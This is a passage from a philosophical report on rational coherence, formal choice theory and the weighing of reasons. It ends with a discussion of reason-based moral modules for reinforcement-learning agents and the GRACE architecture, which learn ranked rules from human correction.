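On the narrow version, rationality requires Jo to intend to use the cleaver, because she has the end and the belief. The wide version doesn't imply this, because it forbids only having the end and the belief without intending the means. Jo can satisfy it by giving up the murder.

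Critics of the wide version reply that it treats too many ways of becoming coherent as equally good. If you believe that you ought to exercise but don't intend to, you could become coherent by forming the intention or by dropping the belief. But dropping the belief just because you don't intend to exercise looks like rationalisation. Defenders answer that separate rules govern which attitudes one may base on which others. One of these rules could forbid dropping the belief for that reason, even though people who have no such belief are coherent.

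Two further objections assume that we have reason to be coherent. Raz argues that if we have reason to do something, we have some reason to take any step that would help us do it. Intending to use the cleaver would make Jo coherent, so she would have some reason to intend it. One can reject Raz's principle, but Setiya needs only the weaker claim that reasons carry over to *necessary* means. If Jo is psychologically unable to give up her plan, intending to use the cleaver may be her only way to become coherent. Michael Bratman thinks the reason to be coherent comes from the value of governing oneself, and suggests that people don't have this reason when they can't change their attitudes. But Jo seems just as incoherent if she can't give up her plan.

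### Why be rational?

A simpler way to block both objections is to deny that there is always a reason to be coherent. Kolodny raised this possibility in 2005 by asking why one should be rational. Nobody needs a further reason to do what they have most reason to do, but if coherence is only a matter of how attitudes fit together, we can fairly ask what is good about it.

Some philosophers answer that we have reason to be coherent because one must be coherent to govern oneself, to be an agent at all, or to be intelligible to others. But one can doubt that these things always require coherence, or that there is always a reason to want them. Others say that the incoherence of some attitudes is itself a reason to avoid them. Kolodny finds it fetishistic to care about coherence for its own sake. He also points out that people normally form beliefs because of evidence, not because the beliefs would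 fit with others they hold. The fact that a belief would make you more coherent looks like the wrong kind of reason to hold it, just as the demon's threat is the wrong kind of reason for admiration.

Lord and Kiesewetter avoid the question by identifying rationality with responding correctly to the reasons one has. On their view, incoherence is always a sign that at least one of a person's attitudes lacks adequate support, rather than a separate fault. For instance, evidence can never adequately support both a claim and its denial, so anyone who believes both has made a mistake. In Jo's case, the mistake is intending the murder.

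This works less well when an end is optional. Suppose you have sufficient reason to go to the supermarket today and sufficient reason not to, and you know you can get there only by bike. Your reasons permit you to intend to go, to believe that you can get there only by bike, and to have no intention of riding it, but the combination is incoherent.

Lord replies that once you intend to go to the supermarket, you have more reason to get on the bike. That is a form of bootstrapping, though a milder one if it applies only to ends that your reasons already permit. Kiesewetter says that people who keep intentions they won't carry out tend to waste time and effort. That is often true, but an idle intention may not always waste time or effort, and the incoherence seems the same when it doesn't.

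A case about degrees of belief is harder to explain in this way. Perhaps your evidence permits you to be either 60 or 61 per cent confident that it will rain, and so 40 or 39 per cent confident that it won't. If you are 61 per cent confident of rain and 40 per cent confident of no rain, each degree of confidence is permissible, but the two add up to 101 per cent. One can reply that evidence never permits more than one precise degree of confidence, but this is controversial.

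Alex Worsnip concludes that coherence is a separate standard and that neither kind of rationality reduces to the other. This view gives the right verdict about the bike and the forecast. It also fits the case of a baseball fan who honestly overestimates how strongly the evidence favours her team. Her belief lacks adequate support, but it doesn't conflict with anything else she thinks. In *Which Reasons?*, Fogal and Worsnip (2021) argue more generally that structural rationality isn't a matter of responding to reasons of *any* kind.

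The two standards may conflict. The pilot in the earlier example correctly calculated that there is enough fuel, then learned that a lack of oxygen may be causing errors. Perhaps the calculation still supports the belief that there is enough fuel, while the warning supports the belief that the evidence for this is inadequate. Responding to the evidence would then mean holding both beliefs, but it seems incoherent to believe something while thinking that one lacks adequate evidence for it. Worsnip accepts that the two kinds of rationality can conflict in special cases like this. He still has to explain which one the pilot should follow, and why coherence should matter when it conflicts with responding to the evidence.

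*Structural rationality and the separateness of requirements* suggests that coherence may matter only as part of a wider ideal, such as responding well to evidence. This makes Kolodny's question less troubling, but in the pilot's case, being coherent appears to differ from responding well to the evidence.

One can also accept that a standard of coherence exists but deny that it has any authority of its own. Kolodny explains why it *seems* to have authority. If you believe that you have conclusive reason to exercise, then from your own point of view you should intend to exercise. You feel pressure because of what you believe your reasons are, and you would feel it even if you were wrong about them. Jo may likewise feel pressure to pick up the cleaver without having any reason to do so.

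The supermarket is a difficult case for this explanation too. You can intend to go there without believing that you have conclusive reason to go, and without any view about whether you ought to get on the bike. You are then ignoring no belief about your reasons, but you still seem irrational. Kolodny's explanation also leaves it unclear why other people criticise Jo as irrational, since they don't share her view of her reasons. And if people need not have any reason to be coherent, it is unclear in what sense coherence is required. The rules of a club can bind members who have no reason to obey them, because the club adopted those rules, but nobody adopted the requirements of coherence.

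## Reasons and the theory of rational choice

The formal theory of rational choice is mostly a theory of coherence. It starts from an agent's preferences, and its axioms require them to fit together. In the standard model, preferences must be:

- complete, so that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them;
- transitive, so that an agent who likes *x* at least as much as *y*, and *y* at least as much as *z*, likes *x* at least as much as *z*.

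An agent who meets both conditions can rank all the options in one list, possibly with ties. A rational choice is then any available option that ranks at least as high as every other.

When the agent doesn't know what an option will lead to, the model adds probabilities. The expected utility of an option *A* is

EU(*A*) = Σ Pr(*s*) × *u*(*A*, *s*),

where the sum covers every possible state *s* of the world, Pr(*s*) is the probability of *s*, and *u*(*A*, *s*) is the utility of doing *A* in *s*. In the case of the flooded mine, if utility is the number of miners saved, the model recommends blocking neither shaft.

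Utility in this sense represents an agent's preferences, not pleasure or benefit. *Expected Comparative Utility Theory* explains that standard decision theory derives it from those preferences by means of a representation theorem. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved the best-known theorem of this kind in the 1940s. If an agent's preferences over gambles are complete and transitive and satisfy the axioms of continuity and independence, then there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Continuity roughly excludes infinitely large differences in value. Independence requires that adding the same chance of the same further outcome to two gambles doesn't change which one the agent prefers.

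The theorem leaves open where preferences come from and whether they can be mistaken. Street's ideally coherent Caligula could satisfy every axiom while torturing people. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Where do preferences come from?*, point out that the standard theory treats preferences over fully described outcomes as fixed. New information can change which action someone prefers, but only by changing what they expect the actions to lead to. If you ask a friend why she became a teacher and not a banker, you are probably asking for her reasons, so "because I preferred teaching" is true but not very informative.

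### Preferences built from motivating reasons

Dietrich and List (2013), in *A reason-based theory of rational choice*, derive an agent's preferences from two more basic things: the set *M* of properties that motivate the agent at the time, and a weighing relation that ranks combinations of properties. The agent likes *x* at least as much as *y* if and only if the motivating properties of *x*, taken together, rank at least as high as those of *y*.

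In their cake example, an agent's weighing relation ranks "sweet and healthy" first, then "healthy", then "sweet", then neither. The agent has to choose between a sweet, unhealthy cake and a healthy one that isn't sweet.

| What motivates the agent | The sweet cake counts as | The healthy cake counts as | Preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweetness only | Sweet | Neither | The sweet cake |
| Sweetness and health | Sweet | Healthy | The healthy cake |
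| Health only | Neither | Healthy | The healthy cake |
| Neither | Neither | Neither | Indifferent |

Someone who used to care only about sweetness might start to care about health after an illness and then prefer the healthy cake. They may have known all along which cake was healthy. What motivates them changes, while the weighing relation stays the same.

Two axioms characterise agents of this kind:

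1. If the same motivating properties are true of two alternatives, the agent is indifferent between them.
2. If further properties become motivating but none of them is true of either alternative, the agent's preference between the two doesn't change.

The main theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy these axioms in every motivational state if and only if a single weighing relation generates all of them. It assumes that if two sets of properties can each motivate the agent, so can the set of properties they share. The proof uses the second axiom to ignore motivating properties that neither alternative has, and the first to replace an alternative with any other that has the same motivating properties. The preference between two alternatives can then depend only on the combination of motivating properties each one has.

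An apparent counterexample to the second axiom involves a man who prefers McDonald's to an organic vegan restaurant. Neither serves wine. He begins to care about whether dinner comes with Bordeaux, which makes him more sophisticated about food, and he now prefers the vegan restaurant. Dietrich and List answer that he has also started to be motivated by the sophistication of the food, a property the vegan restaurant has. This is plausible, but a theorist who can add a hidden property whenever a preference shifts will never find a counterexample. The axiom is testable only if the theorist first settles which properties could motivate the man.

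The weighing relation need not be transitive, even if the agent's preferences are. In one example, every car on the market has exactly two of three properties. The Hummer is fast and big, the Beetle is fast and green, and the Hybrid is big and green. An agent could rank "fast" above "big", "big" above "green" and "green" above "fast" without having intransitive preferences in any single motivational state. When all three properties motivate the agent, for instance, the weighing relation only has to rank pairs of properties. A second theorem excludes such cycles if, for every combination of properties, some alternative has exactly those properties. Adding a car that is only fast, one that is only big and one that is only green would force the agent to rank the three properties consistently.

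Under uncertainty, similar axioms yield a number *W* for each combination of properties. The utility of an alternative is the *W* of its motivating properties, and the agent maximises expected utility. Standard theory is the special case in which the motivating properties never change. Dietrich and List therefore keep expected utility and explain where the utilities come from.

### What a normative version needs

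The theory concerns motivating reasons, so it explains preferences without justifying them. In one of its examples, a policy maker prefers invading an oil-producing country to investing in renewable energy because only cheap oil motivates him, and his preferences satisfy both axioms.

To make the theory normative, Dietrich and List replace the set of motivating reasons with the set of normative reasons, and the agent's actual preferences with those the agent *ought* to have. The mathematics doesn't change, but the formal theory doesn't specify which properties are normative reasons or which ways of weighing them are acceptable, so someone has to specify these separately.

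This approach separates two mistakes that are easy to confuse. The policy maker may be ignoring the war that an invasion would involve, or he may be considering it but giving it too little weight. Similarly, two people who agree on all the facts may disagree about which properties matter or how much they matter. List and Dietrich extended the approach to moral theories in *What matters and how it matters* (2017).

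They also distinguish justified preferences from merely justifiable ones. A preference is justifiable if acceptable reasons and an acceptable weighing would lead to it, even if the agent reached it in some other way. The corrupt Chancellor's preference for a sugar tax is justifiable, because the tax will improve children's health, but it isn't justified, because her motive is her husband's profits.

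One limitation of the theory is that it counts anything that affects the ranking as a reason. If coercion stops a promise from being a reason, keeping a coerced promise should rank differently from keeping a free one. The first axiom then requires that coercion, or its absence, be one of the reasons. Holists such as Dancy say that coercion is only a disabler, not a reason itself. The theory can represent how coercion affects what one ought to prefer, but it does not distinguish reasons from things that matter without being reasons.

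### The polite guest

Amartya Sen described a dinner guest who would like a large slice of cake but thinks it rude to take the largest one on offer. The guest takes the medium slice when there is a large, a medium and a small one, but takes the small slice if the large one has already gone. No fixed ranking of the slices explains both choices, because the guest's choice between medium and small reverses when the large slice is gone.

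Sen's conditions *alpha* and *beta* show what has gone wrong:

- Alpha: an option that you may choose from a menu is still one you may choose after other options are removed.
- Beta: if you may choose either of two options from a menu, then after more options are added you may still choose both or you may choose neither.

When menus are finite, a pattern of choice satisfies both conditions if and only if some complete, transitive ranking yields it. The guest violates alpha because the medium slice is no longer choosable once the large one is removed.

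*Reason-based choice and context-dependence* (Dietrich and List 2016) explains such choices by allowing an option's properties to depend on what else is on the menu. In this example, a slice is polite if it isn't the largest on offer. The guest ranks any polite slice above any impolite one and otherwise prefers larger slices. The medium slice is polite when the large one is there and impolite when it isn't, so the guest's choice can change even though the ranking of properties stays the same.

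One could instead say that the guest faces different options, because taking the medium slice when it is the largest is a different act from taking it when it is the second largest. Dietrich and List reply that, in a clear sense, it is the same slice. They add that we usually have to learn from someone's choices which properties matter to them, so we can't build those properties into the description of the options beforehand.

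Dietrich and List contrast politeness with a second way in which the menu can matter. In a similar example, Polite Pauline avoids taking the last fruit of its kind from a basket, and Weak-willed William does the same unless the basket contains chocolate-covered fruit, whose smell makes him forget his manners. Pauline always cares about the same properties, one of which depends on what else is in the basket, whereas the basket changes which properties William cares about. They associate the first pattern with sophisticated choice and the second with bounded rationality. They don't claim that this always holds, and it can't, because a change in what motivates someone may be a response to a good reason. Whether William is at fault depends on whether the smell of chocolate is a reason to stop being polite, which the formal theory leaves open.

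### Permissions that no ranking can produce

The conditions apply to what reasons permit as well as to what people choose. In Kamm's case, if your only options are to stand by or to save the child from the fire, you may do either. If you could also keep your promise to meet a friend, you may save the child or keep the promise, but you may not stand by.

These permissions satisfy alpha, because saving the child and keeping the promise are both permissible when all three options are available, and each is still permissible in every smaller menu that includes it. But they violate beta, because standing by and saving the child are both permissible when they are the only options, yet adding the option of keeping the promise makes only standing by impermissible.

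It follows that no complete, transitive ranking makes exactly the top-ranked options permissible:

1. If both options in the pair are permissible, standing by and saving the child must rank equally.
2. If saving the child is permissible when all three options are available, it must rank at least as high as keeping the promise.
3. Standing by must then also rank at least as high as keeping the promise.
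4. So standing by must be permissible when all three options are available, which it isn't.

The promise only adds an option that beats standing by, whereas the large slice in the polite guest's case changes how the medium slice compares with the small one. Dietrich and List cite Marcel Richter's theorem about when *some* preference relation, not necessarily a transitive one, can generate a pattern of choices. Roughly, if an option is choosable in the presence of each of its rivals, in some menu or other, it must be choosable from a menu that contains them all. Kamm's permissions satisfy this condition. The relation that generates them is complete, but its ties aren't transitive: standing by ties with saving the child, and saving the child ties with keeping the promise, but keeping the promise beats standing by.

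One can restore a transitive ranking by counting standing by as a different and worse option when you could have kept your promise. The broken promise gives some reason to describe it this way. But saving the child would still have to tie with standing by, as would saving both the child and the dog, since you may stand by instead of doing either. The two rescues would therefore rank equally, although saving the dog as well is better, so the ranking would show only what is permissible.

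None of this shows that Kamm's permissions are irrational. There may be a sound ranking of the three options from best to worst, with the rescue at the top. The standard model is wrong here only if it never permits choosing less than the best.

### Incomplete preferences and money pumps

Parity challenges the model more directly, because it affects whether options can be ranked at all. If your reasons for a career in law and a career in philosophy are on a par, you may well have no preference between the two careers. *Take the sugar* (Hare 2010) describes a lack of preference that is insensitive to mild sweetening. You prefer philosophy with an extra $100 a year to philosophy without it, but you have no preference between law and philosophy, with or without the extra money. As in Chang's small-improvement argument, law and philosophy can't be tied, so your preferences are incomplete.

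The best-known argument that this is irrational is the money pump. It works most clearly against cyclical preferences. Suppose a buyer compares cars two at a time and considers only the properties on which the two differ. With the weighing relation described above, the buyer prefers the Beetle to the Hybrid, the Hybrid to the Hummer and the Hummer to the Beetle. A dealer could charge a small fee for each swap to a preferred car and bring the buyer back to the original car with less money.

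The argument against incomplete preferences runs like this:

1. You have the philosophy career with the extra $100, and someone offers you the law career instead. You have no preference, so you may accept.
2. Then someone offers you the philosophy career without the extra $100. Again you have no preference, so you may accept.
3. You now have something you like less than what you started with, and every step was permissible.

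The obvious reply is that your preferences permit you to accept both offers but don't require it, whereas the car buyer's preferences require every swap. A critic can answer that rationality shouldn't even permit a series of choices that is sure to leave you worse off.

A stronger reply is that you can follow a policy of never accepting something worse than an option you have already given up. You would then take the law career and refuse the second swap. Some object that this policy lets the past affect a choice that should depend only on what is still available. But the policy only selects among options your reasons already permit, so following it never requires you to do something you have reason to avoid. If you know about both offers in advance, you can also compare whole plans and reject the one that ends in philosophy without the $100.

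These replies seem sufficient to me, although we still need an account of consistency over time for people with incomplete preferences, the same account we needed for Tenenbaum's example. Some economists have also criticized completeness. Robert Aumann wrote in 1962 that it was perhaps the most questionable of the axioms, and that he found it hard to accept even as an ideal.

### A dollar in one of two boxes

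Incomplete preferences cause more trouble when the agent is uncertain. *Hard Choices Made Harder* restates a puzzle of Hare's about two closed boxes. In one version, a fair coin has determined which box contains a voucher for a skiing holiday and which contains one for a beach holiday. The holidays are on a par for you, and an extra dollar wouldn't change that. Someone then adds a dollar to the larger box. You may take one box, and you don't know how the coin landed.

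| Box | Contents if heads | Contents if tails |
|---|---|---|
| Larger | Skiing and $1 | Beach and $1 |
| Regular | Beach | Skiing |

Hare favours taking the dollar because each box gives you an even chance of either holiday, and only the larger one also gives you a dollar. The usual way to make this precise is to represent incomplete preferences by several utility functions, one for each way of completing them. You prefer one gamble to another if it has a higher expected utility on every function.

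Suppose one function gives skiing 10 and the beach 6, another gives skiing 6 and the beach 10, and both give the dollar 0.1. The functions rank skiing with a dollar and the beach without one differently, so you have no preference between those two options. But on both functions, the larger box has an expected utility of 8.1 and the regular box has 8, so you should take the larger box.

Schoenfield, among others, defends the opposing answer, that you may take either box. If the coin landed heads, the choice is between skiing with a dollar and the beach. If it landed tails, the choice is between the beach with a dollar and skiing. You have no preference in either case. You already know that you would have no preference if you looked inside, so it is hard to see why you must have one when you haven't looked.

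An argument for taking the larger box uses an imaginary third box, which has the same holiday as the larger box but no dollar:

1. The larger box is better than the third box, because it contains the same holiday and a dollar more however the coin landed.
2. The third box is exactly as good as the regular box, because each gives you an even chance of either holiday.
3. So the larger box is better than the regular box.

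Someone who thinks you may take either box has to reject the second step and say that the third box and the regular box are only on a par. But if you care only about which holiday you get, it shouldn't matter whether heads or tails brings you the skiing.

The argument about looking inside is weaker than it appears, because what you would prefer with full information isn't always a good guide to what to do without it. If you knew where the miners were, you would never leave both shafts open, yet you should leave both open when you don't know. An opponent can reply that your informed preferences about the mine depend on where the miners are, whereas here you would lack a preference either way. But the things you would lack a preference between differ in the two cases, and choosing a box means choosing both possibilities together. If a thousand people each faced this choice with a separate coin,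 taking the larger box every time would produce about the same mix of holidays and an extra $1,000.

Bader (2017), in *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening*, argues that we should prefer a gamble that stochastically dominates another, even when we can't compare all the outcomes. One gamble stochastically dominates another if, for every outcome, it gives you at least as high a probability of getting something at least as good, and for some outcome it gives you a higher probability. The larger box dominates the regular one, so this principle also favours it. For example, the larger box gives you an even chance of something at least as good as skiing with a dollar, and the regular box gives you no chance of that.

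Both answers have drawbacks, and *Hard Choices Made Harder* argues for a more general impossibility result, that no decision theory for preferences of this kind can satisfy all of a handful of constraints that each seem plausible. Defenders of parity will therefore have to give up some plausible claim about risk. In Hare's case, the best one to give up seems to be the claim that you may take any box whose contents you wouldn't disprefer if you saw them.

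### Measuring a reason by expected value

If we can use expected value to determine which option is better, we might also use it to determine how much a reason weighs. *Comparative Value and the Weight of Reasons* (Sher 2018) builds a formal model of this idea. Schwarz's *Sher on the weight of reasons* explains the idea as measuring a reason by how much learning that reason would change the desirability of an act.

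A simple version would define the weight of a reason *R* for an act *A* as

*w*(*R*, *A*) = EV(*A* | *R*) − EV(*A*),

where EV(*A*) is the expected value of *A* and EV(*A* | *R*) is its expected value given *R*. But suppose *R* is that you will win the lottery and *A* is getting a coffee. Having a coffee and a fortune is better than just having a coffee, so *R* increases the expected value of getting a coffee. It is still no reason to get one.

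Sher avoids this by comparing the act with an alternative *B*. Let EV(*A* vs *B*) be the expected difference in value between the two. Then

*w*(*R*, *A* vs *B*) = EV(*A* vs *B* | *R*) − EV(*A* vs *B*).

Winning the lottery makes getting a coffee and staying at your desk better by the same amount, so it has no weight in the choice between them. Suppose instead that taking an umbrella is better than leaving it by 10 units if it rains and worse by 2 if it doesn't. If the chance of rain is 30 per cent, the expected difference is 0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 2 = 1.6. Learning that it will rain raises the difference to 10, so the rain has a weight of 10 − 1.6 = 8.4.

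In the model, the weights of two reasons add up if learning one doesn't change the weight of the other. Otherwise, their combined weight is the weight of the first plus the weight the second has once you know the first. In the earlier example of heat and rain as reasons not to go for a run, suppose running is better than staying in by 2 units on average, but worse by 2 given heat, by 1 given rain, and by 1 given both. Heat then has a weight of −4 and rain has −3, but together they have −3, not −7. Once you know that it is hot, learning that it will also rain makes running 1 unit better, so rain becomes a reason to run. Holists expect reasons to interact in this way, and in the model this follows from ordinary calculations of expected value.

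The difficulty is what the probabilities mean. If they measure the agent's confidence, a reason weighs less the surer the agent already is of it. If the agent is 90 per cent confident of rain, the expected difference is already 8.8, so learning that it will rain has a weight of only 1.2. But rain isn't a weaker reason to take an umbrella in a place where it nearly always rains.

Sher appeals instead to "deliberative probabilities", which don't reflect everything the agent knows. To make the wrongness of murder a very strong reason against murder, he has to suppose that the deliberative probability that murder is wrong is close to zero, which Schwarz finds bizarre. Schwarz also points out that if we choose the probabilities to fit our judgements about weight, they can't explain those judgements. We also can't then check independently whether two reasons affect each other's weight. Using the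 probabilities the evidence supports would make the model more informative, but well-supported facts could still never be very strong reasons.

Schwarz considers another formula, which subtracts the value of the reason itself:

*w*(*R*, *A*) = V(*A* and *R*) − V(*R*) − V(*A*).

This formula compares how much the act improves things given *R* with how much it improves things in general, so the lottery winnings cancel out without the need for an alternative act. But it can lead us to mistake signs for causes. Suppose you learn that a gene causes both cancer and a desire to smoke, and that smoking is pleasant and doesn't itself cause cancer. On this formula, what you learned may count against smoking, because smoking would be a sign that you have the gene. Schwarz thinks a causal measure of value could fix this, but he isn't sure the formula is a good model of reasons.

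Sher's measure also has trouble with the cases that count against the Evidence view. The newspaper report about the minister, for example, could greatly increase the expected value of her resigning without being her reason to resign. Sher's formula may be a good measure of how much a piece of information should affect a decision, but that is different from how much a fact counts in favour of an act.

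### When reasons support maximising expected utility

An agent can maximise expected utility, in the standard sense, and still ignore every good reason. Reasons support maximising expected utility only if the utilities measure how strongly reasons favour the outcomes, and not just how much the agent wants them. *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) calls this strength of reasons "choiceworthiness", to avoid confusion with utility and value. On its account, reasons depend on the facts, and rationality consists in responding correctly to one's *beliefs* about reasons. Maximising expected choiceworthiness is one way to do that when those beliefs are uncertain.

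The case for maximising it is strongest when only one kind of reason matters and it comes in measurable amounts. In the mine, every life counts equally and nothing else is at stake, so it makes sense to compare the expected numbers of lives saved. Wedgwood's argument, described earlier, extends this to several kinds of reasons, if each kind and the overall balance rank every gamble consistently. Reasons that are on a par don't meet that condition. They may still favour one gamble over another, as with Hare's boxes, but they won't rank them all.

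Maximising also requires too much if reasons can justify an act without requiring it. The rescue is better than standing by, so a rule of maximising moral value would require it. One could instead calculate the expected value of each kind of weight. On the earlier illustrative numbers, saving six children from the burning building has a requiring weight of 600, and avoiding severe burns has a justifying weight of 500. If the burns are certain but the children may already have escaped, you would have to go in only if the chance that they are inside is more than five in six. This naturally extends the theory of two weights, but it no longer maximises a single quantity.

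Another difficulty is that some reasons depend on the chances themselves. Suppose it would be equally good for Ann or Bea to have the concert ticket promised to both. Tossing a coin then has the same expected utility as simply giving Ann the ticket, but it seems fairer. A defender of expected utility can say that Ann's getting the ticket after a fair toss is a better outcome than her getting it because you picked her. This redescribes the outcomes, as with the polite guest's slices of cake, and it is reasonable here because fairness is a reason. But if any difference between two situations could make them different outcomes, no pattern of choice would violate the axioms. We need a view about which differences are reasons before we can use the axioms to judge anyone irrational.

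Very small probabilities raise a different doubt. Suppose you can either save four people for certain or take a one-in-a-billion chance of saving five billion. The gamble saves five people on average, so maximising the expected number of lives saved requires you to take it, although you will almost certainly save nobody. *Exceeding Expectations* proposes that rationality requires you only to avoid stochastically dominated options. By itself, this rule permits saving the four, because that gives you a much better chance of saving at least one person. But the rule also seems too permissive, since it doesn't require you to prefer an even chance of saving a hundred people to saving one for certain.

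The paper answers that we are usually very uncertain about how much value the world will contain whatever we do. If we add this background uncertainty to both options, the more ordinary gamble can become stochastically dominant, because it gives a better chance of reaching any given total. A gamble that depends on a sufficiently tiny probability of an enormous benefit doesn't become dominant. If that is right, reasons can support much of what expected utility theory recommends in everyday cases without requiring anyone to let four people die for a one-in-a-billion chance. The result depends on how large and widely spread the background uncertainty is, and it applies most naturally to agents who care about the total value in the world. Someone choosing only between two holidays may have no such uncertainty.

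## Reasons in the design of AI systems

In reinforcement learning, a common way of training AI systems, a system acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward after each step and learns which actions lead to the most reward. The designer writes the reward function, which sets the reward for each outcome. Like the utilities of standard choice theory, these rewards don't show whether the system's goals are good.

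Suppose a delivery robot is about to cross a narrow bridge when someone falls into the water nearby. Its designers could have prepared it for this in several ways:

- With a *reward function*, they give it more points for a rescue than for a delivery.
- With *preferences*, they ask people which of its possible responses they prefer and train it to produce responses of that kind.
- With *fixed rules*, they forbid it to carry on delivering while someone is drowning.
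- With *reasons*, they have it treat the person's danger as a consideration in favour of a rescue, which other considerations can outweigh.

Rewards can also make one consideration outweigh another, so the last approach differs from the first mainly in keeping considerations separate and visible. A designer can see which consideration prevailed and add a new one without recalculating all the numbers.

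Developers of language models have relied heavily on preferences. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), Tan Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argued that a preference for one answer over another leaves out the values behind it, that a single utility function can't represent values that resist comparison, and that expected utility theory doesn't settle which preferences are acceptable. They concluded that an AI system should instead meet standards suited to its social role, such as that of an assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards.

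The point about acceptable preferences is the hardest to answer. A defender could appeal to the preferences people would have if they were informed and coherent, but Street's Caligula is informed and coherent too. The defender can also point out that preferences matter again when people negotiate the standards, but negotiators can ask one another for reasons, so a preference no longer settles the matter by itself.

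### A delivery agent that learns from correction

Baum and colleagues, whose 2024 version of Horty's logic appeared earlier in this report, designed an agent for a simplified version of the bridge case. Its world is a grid with two shores joined by a narrow bridge over water. The agent has to deliver a package to the far shore. People wander around and sometimes fall into the water, where they drown unless the agent pulls them out in time. If the agent steps onto a bridge square where someone is standing, it pushes that person into the water.

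One part of the agent learns by reinforcement to deliver packages quickly. Before each move, a separate module works out which moves are permissible:

1. It lists the morally relevant facts, such as that someone is on the bridge or that someone is drowning.
2. It applies its default rules. One rule leads from a person on the bridge to waiting, and another leads from a drowning person to a rescue.
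3. It checks whether any single move would serve all the resulting obligations. If none would, it records that they conflict.
4. It uses the priorities among the rules to find the proper scenarios. If there are several, it picks one at random.
5. It blocks every move that doesn't serve the obligations in that scenario, and the learner chooses among the rest.

The agent starts with no rules. When it does something impermissible, a judge tells it what it should have done and why. Suppose it has learned the rescue rule and the waiting rule but no priority between them, and someone on the bridge is blocking the way to a drowning person. The agent chooses to wait. The judge says it should have attempted the rescue because someone was drowning. The module then ranks the rescue rule above the waiting rule. If the agent had not yet learned the rescue rule, the module would have added it.

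People often correct each other this way, which makes the method easy to use. But the new ranking applies beyond the case that prompted it, including when the drowning person could easily hold on until the bridge is clear. Horty's logic allows further rules about when one reason takes priority over another, but the judge can't include them in the message. If a second judge later made the opposite objection, each rule would have to rank above the other, which is impossible in a priority order. Baum and colleagues leave inconsistent corrections to future work.

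### What the tests found

Dargasz (2025) built and tested such an agent in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*. One neural network learned to deliver, another to rescue, and a third to predict which moves would push someone off the bridge. The judge was a program with fixed rules. It always ranked rescuing above not pushing anyone, on the assumption that a judge wouldn't know how long the drowning person could survive.

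Dargasz compared this agent with one that learned from rewards alone. An algorithm calculated how much weight the second agent's moral rewards needed for its highest-reward strategy to also be the morally best one. The table gives results for 1,000 runs of each test, and both agents delivered the package in every run.

| Agent and test | Runs with someone in the water | Rescues | People pushed |
|---|---|---|---|
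| Reasons, small grid | 631 | 631 | 44 |
| Rewards, small grid | 874 | 874 | 0 |
| Reasons, conflict in every run, 10% chance of drowning per step | 1,000 | 761 | 456 |
| Reasons, conflict in every run, 30% chance of drowning per step | 1,000 | 413 | 450 |
| Reasons, larger grid | 577 | 568 | 40 |

On the small grid, the reason-based agent pushed someone only in the 44 runs where its obligations conflicted, as the judge had taught it to. The reward-based agent pushed nobody and still completed every rescue. It had learned that it could let the person on the bridge move on and still arrive in time. It had also learned where someone would fall in, and went there to wait. The reason-based agent carried out fewer rescues because it often finished its delivery before anyone fell.

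Dargasz objects that the reward-based agent relied on details specific to this grid, such as the exact drowning time, which a robot in the real world wouldn't know. That is a good reason not to trust the agent's strategy elsewhere, but it doesn't show that rushing across the bridge is a good strategy, since anyone who can see that there is time to wait should wait.

In the tests with random drowning, a collision had an even chance of pushing the person on the bridge into the water. The agent still attempted rescues when most of them failed, because its rules are based on facts, not chances. Dargasz sees an advantage in this, since a morally trivial change in the odds, say from 10 to 11 per cent, can't reverse the agent's behaviour, but accepts that a large change might matter. The logic only ranks reasons, and finding the point at which a rescue is no longer worth the risk to the person on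 the bridge would require a weight for each reason.

The design also still relies on rewards, so the agent can recognise the right reason but misinterpret what it requires. The judge expected the agent to stay off the bridge while anyone else was on it, but the network responsible for behaviour on the bridge learned only to avoid pushing people, because Dargasz's reward function penalised nothing else.

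The moral and practical parts are not fully separable. In a grid where a person permanently blocked one bridge, a delivery network trained without the moral restrictions kept heading for that bridge, and it delivered nothing in 1,000 runs once the restrictions were active. When trained with the restrictions from the start, it used the other bridge and delivered every time.

The reason-based agent performed well on the larger grid, which had 81 squares, three bridges and four people, whereas calculating moral weights for its rival exceeded a two-hour limit. This is an advantage over one particular rival, but a test of two rules on 81 squares is weak evidence about a world with thousands of relevant considerations. When Dargasz made a small change, moving the place where people fell in, the agent kept heading for the old place and made only 99 rescues in 396 runs with someone in the water.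 Replacing the rescue network solved the problem without changes to the other networks or the rules.

The design also gives moral reasons strict priority over the task. In one test, the person in the water was in no danger of drowning, and the agent could have delivered its package on the way to the rescue by taking a slightly longer route. It took the shortest route instead. A theory with separate justifying and requiring weights could permit the detour, because the delivery might justify a harmless delay without requiring one.

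Dargasz eventually wants human judges, but worries that relying on public opinion would make popularity the test of a good reason. One suggestion is to involve ethicists and to start the agent with reasons that many moral theories accept. As its designers stress, the logic doesn't presuppose a moral theory, but whoever ranks rescuing above not pushing builds their position on a disputed moral question into the agent.

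### GRACE

In *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) extend the design to almost any kind of AI agent, including language models. They object to the usual practice of training one network both to pursue a task and to respect moral limits, because outsiders can't easily see, test or challenge the basis for its decisions. In GRACE, a moral module determines which types of action are permissible, a decision-making module chooses a specific action, and a guard checks that the action belongs to a permissible type.

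GRACE represents reasons as patterns with a blank, X, to fill in. The paper's example is an imaginary therapy assistant with two rules:

- D(X) → protect X. If X is private information, protect it.
- W(X) → follow X. If the patient expresses a wish X, follow it.

The second rule, which protects privacy, has priority. A patient writes to the assistant that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. The patient's location is private, so the moral module only allows the assistant to protect it, and the assistant does nothing. A human adviser objects that the assistant should have reported the danger because the harm was foreseeable. The module then adds a third rule, F(X) → report X, where F(X) means that X is a foreseeable harm, and ranks it above the privacy rule.

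Suppose the patient sends the same message but also asks the assistant not to intervene. All three rules apply. The rule to report the danger defeats the rule to protect the location, but neither reporting nor following the patient's wish outranks the other. The moral module therefore permits either, and the decision-making module chooses between them, perhaps after estimating how serious the danger is. If it chooses to report, the guard checks, for example, that the number to be called is an emergency number.

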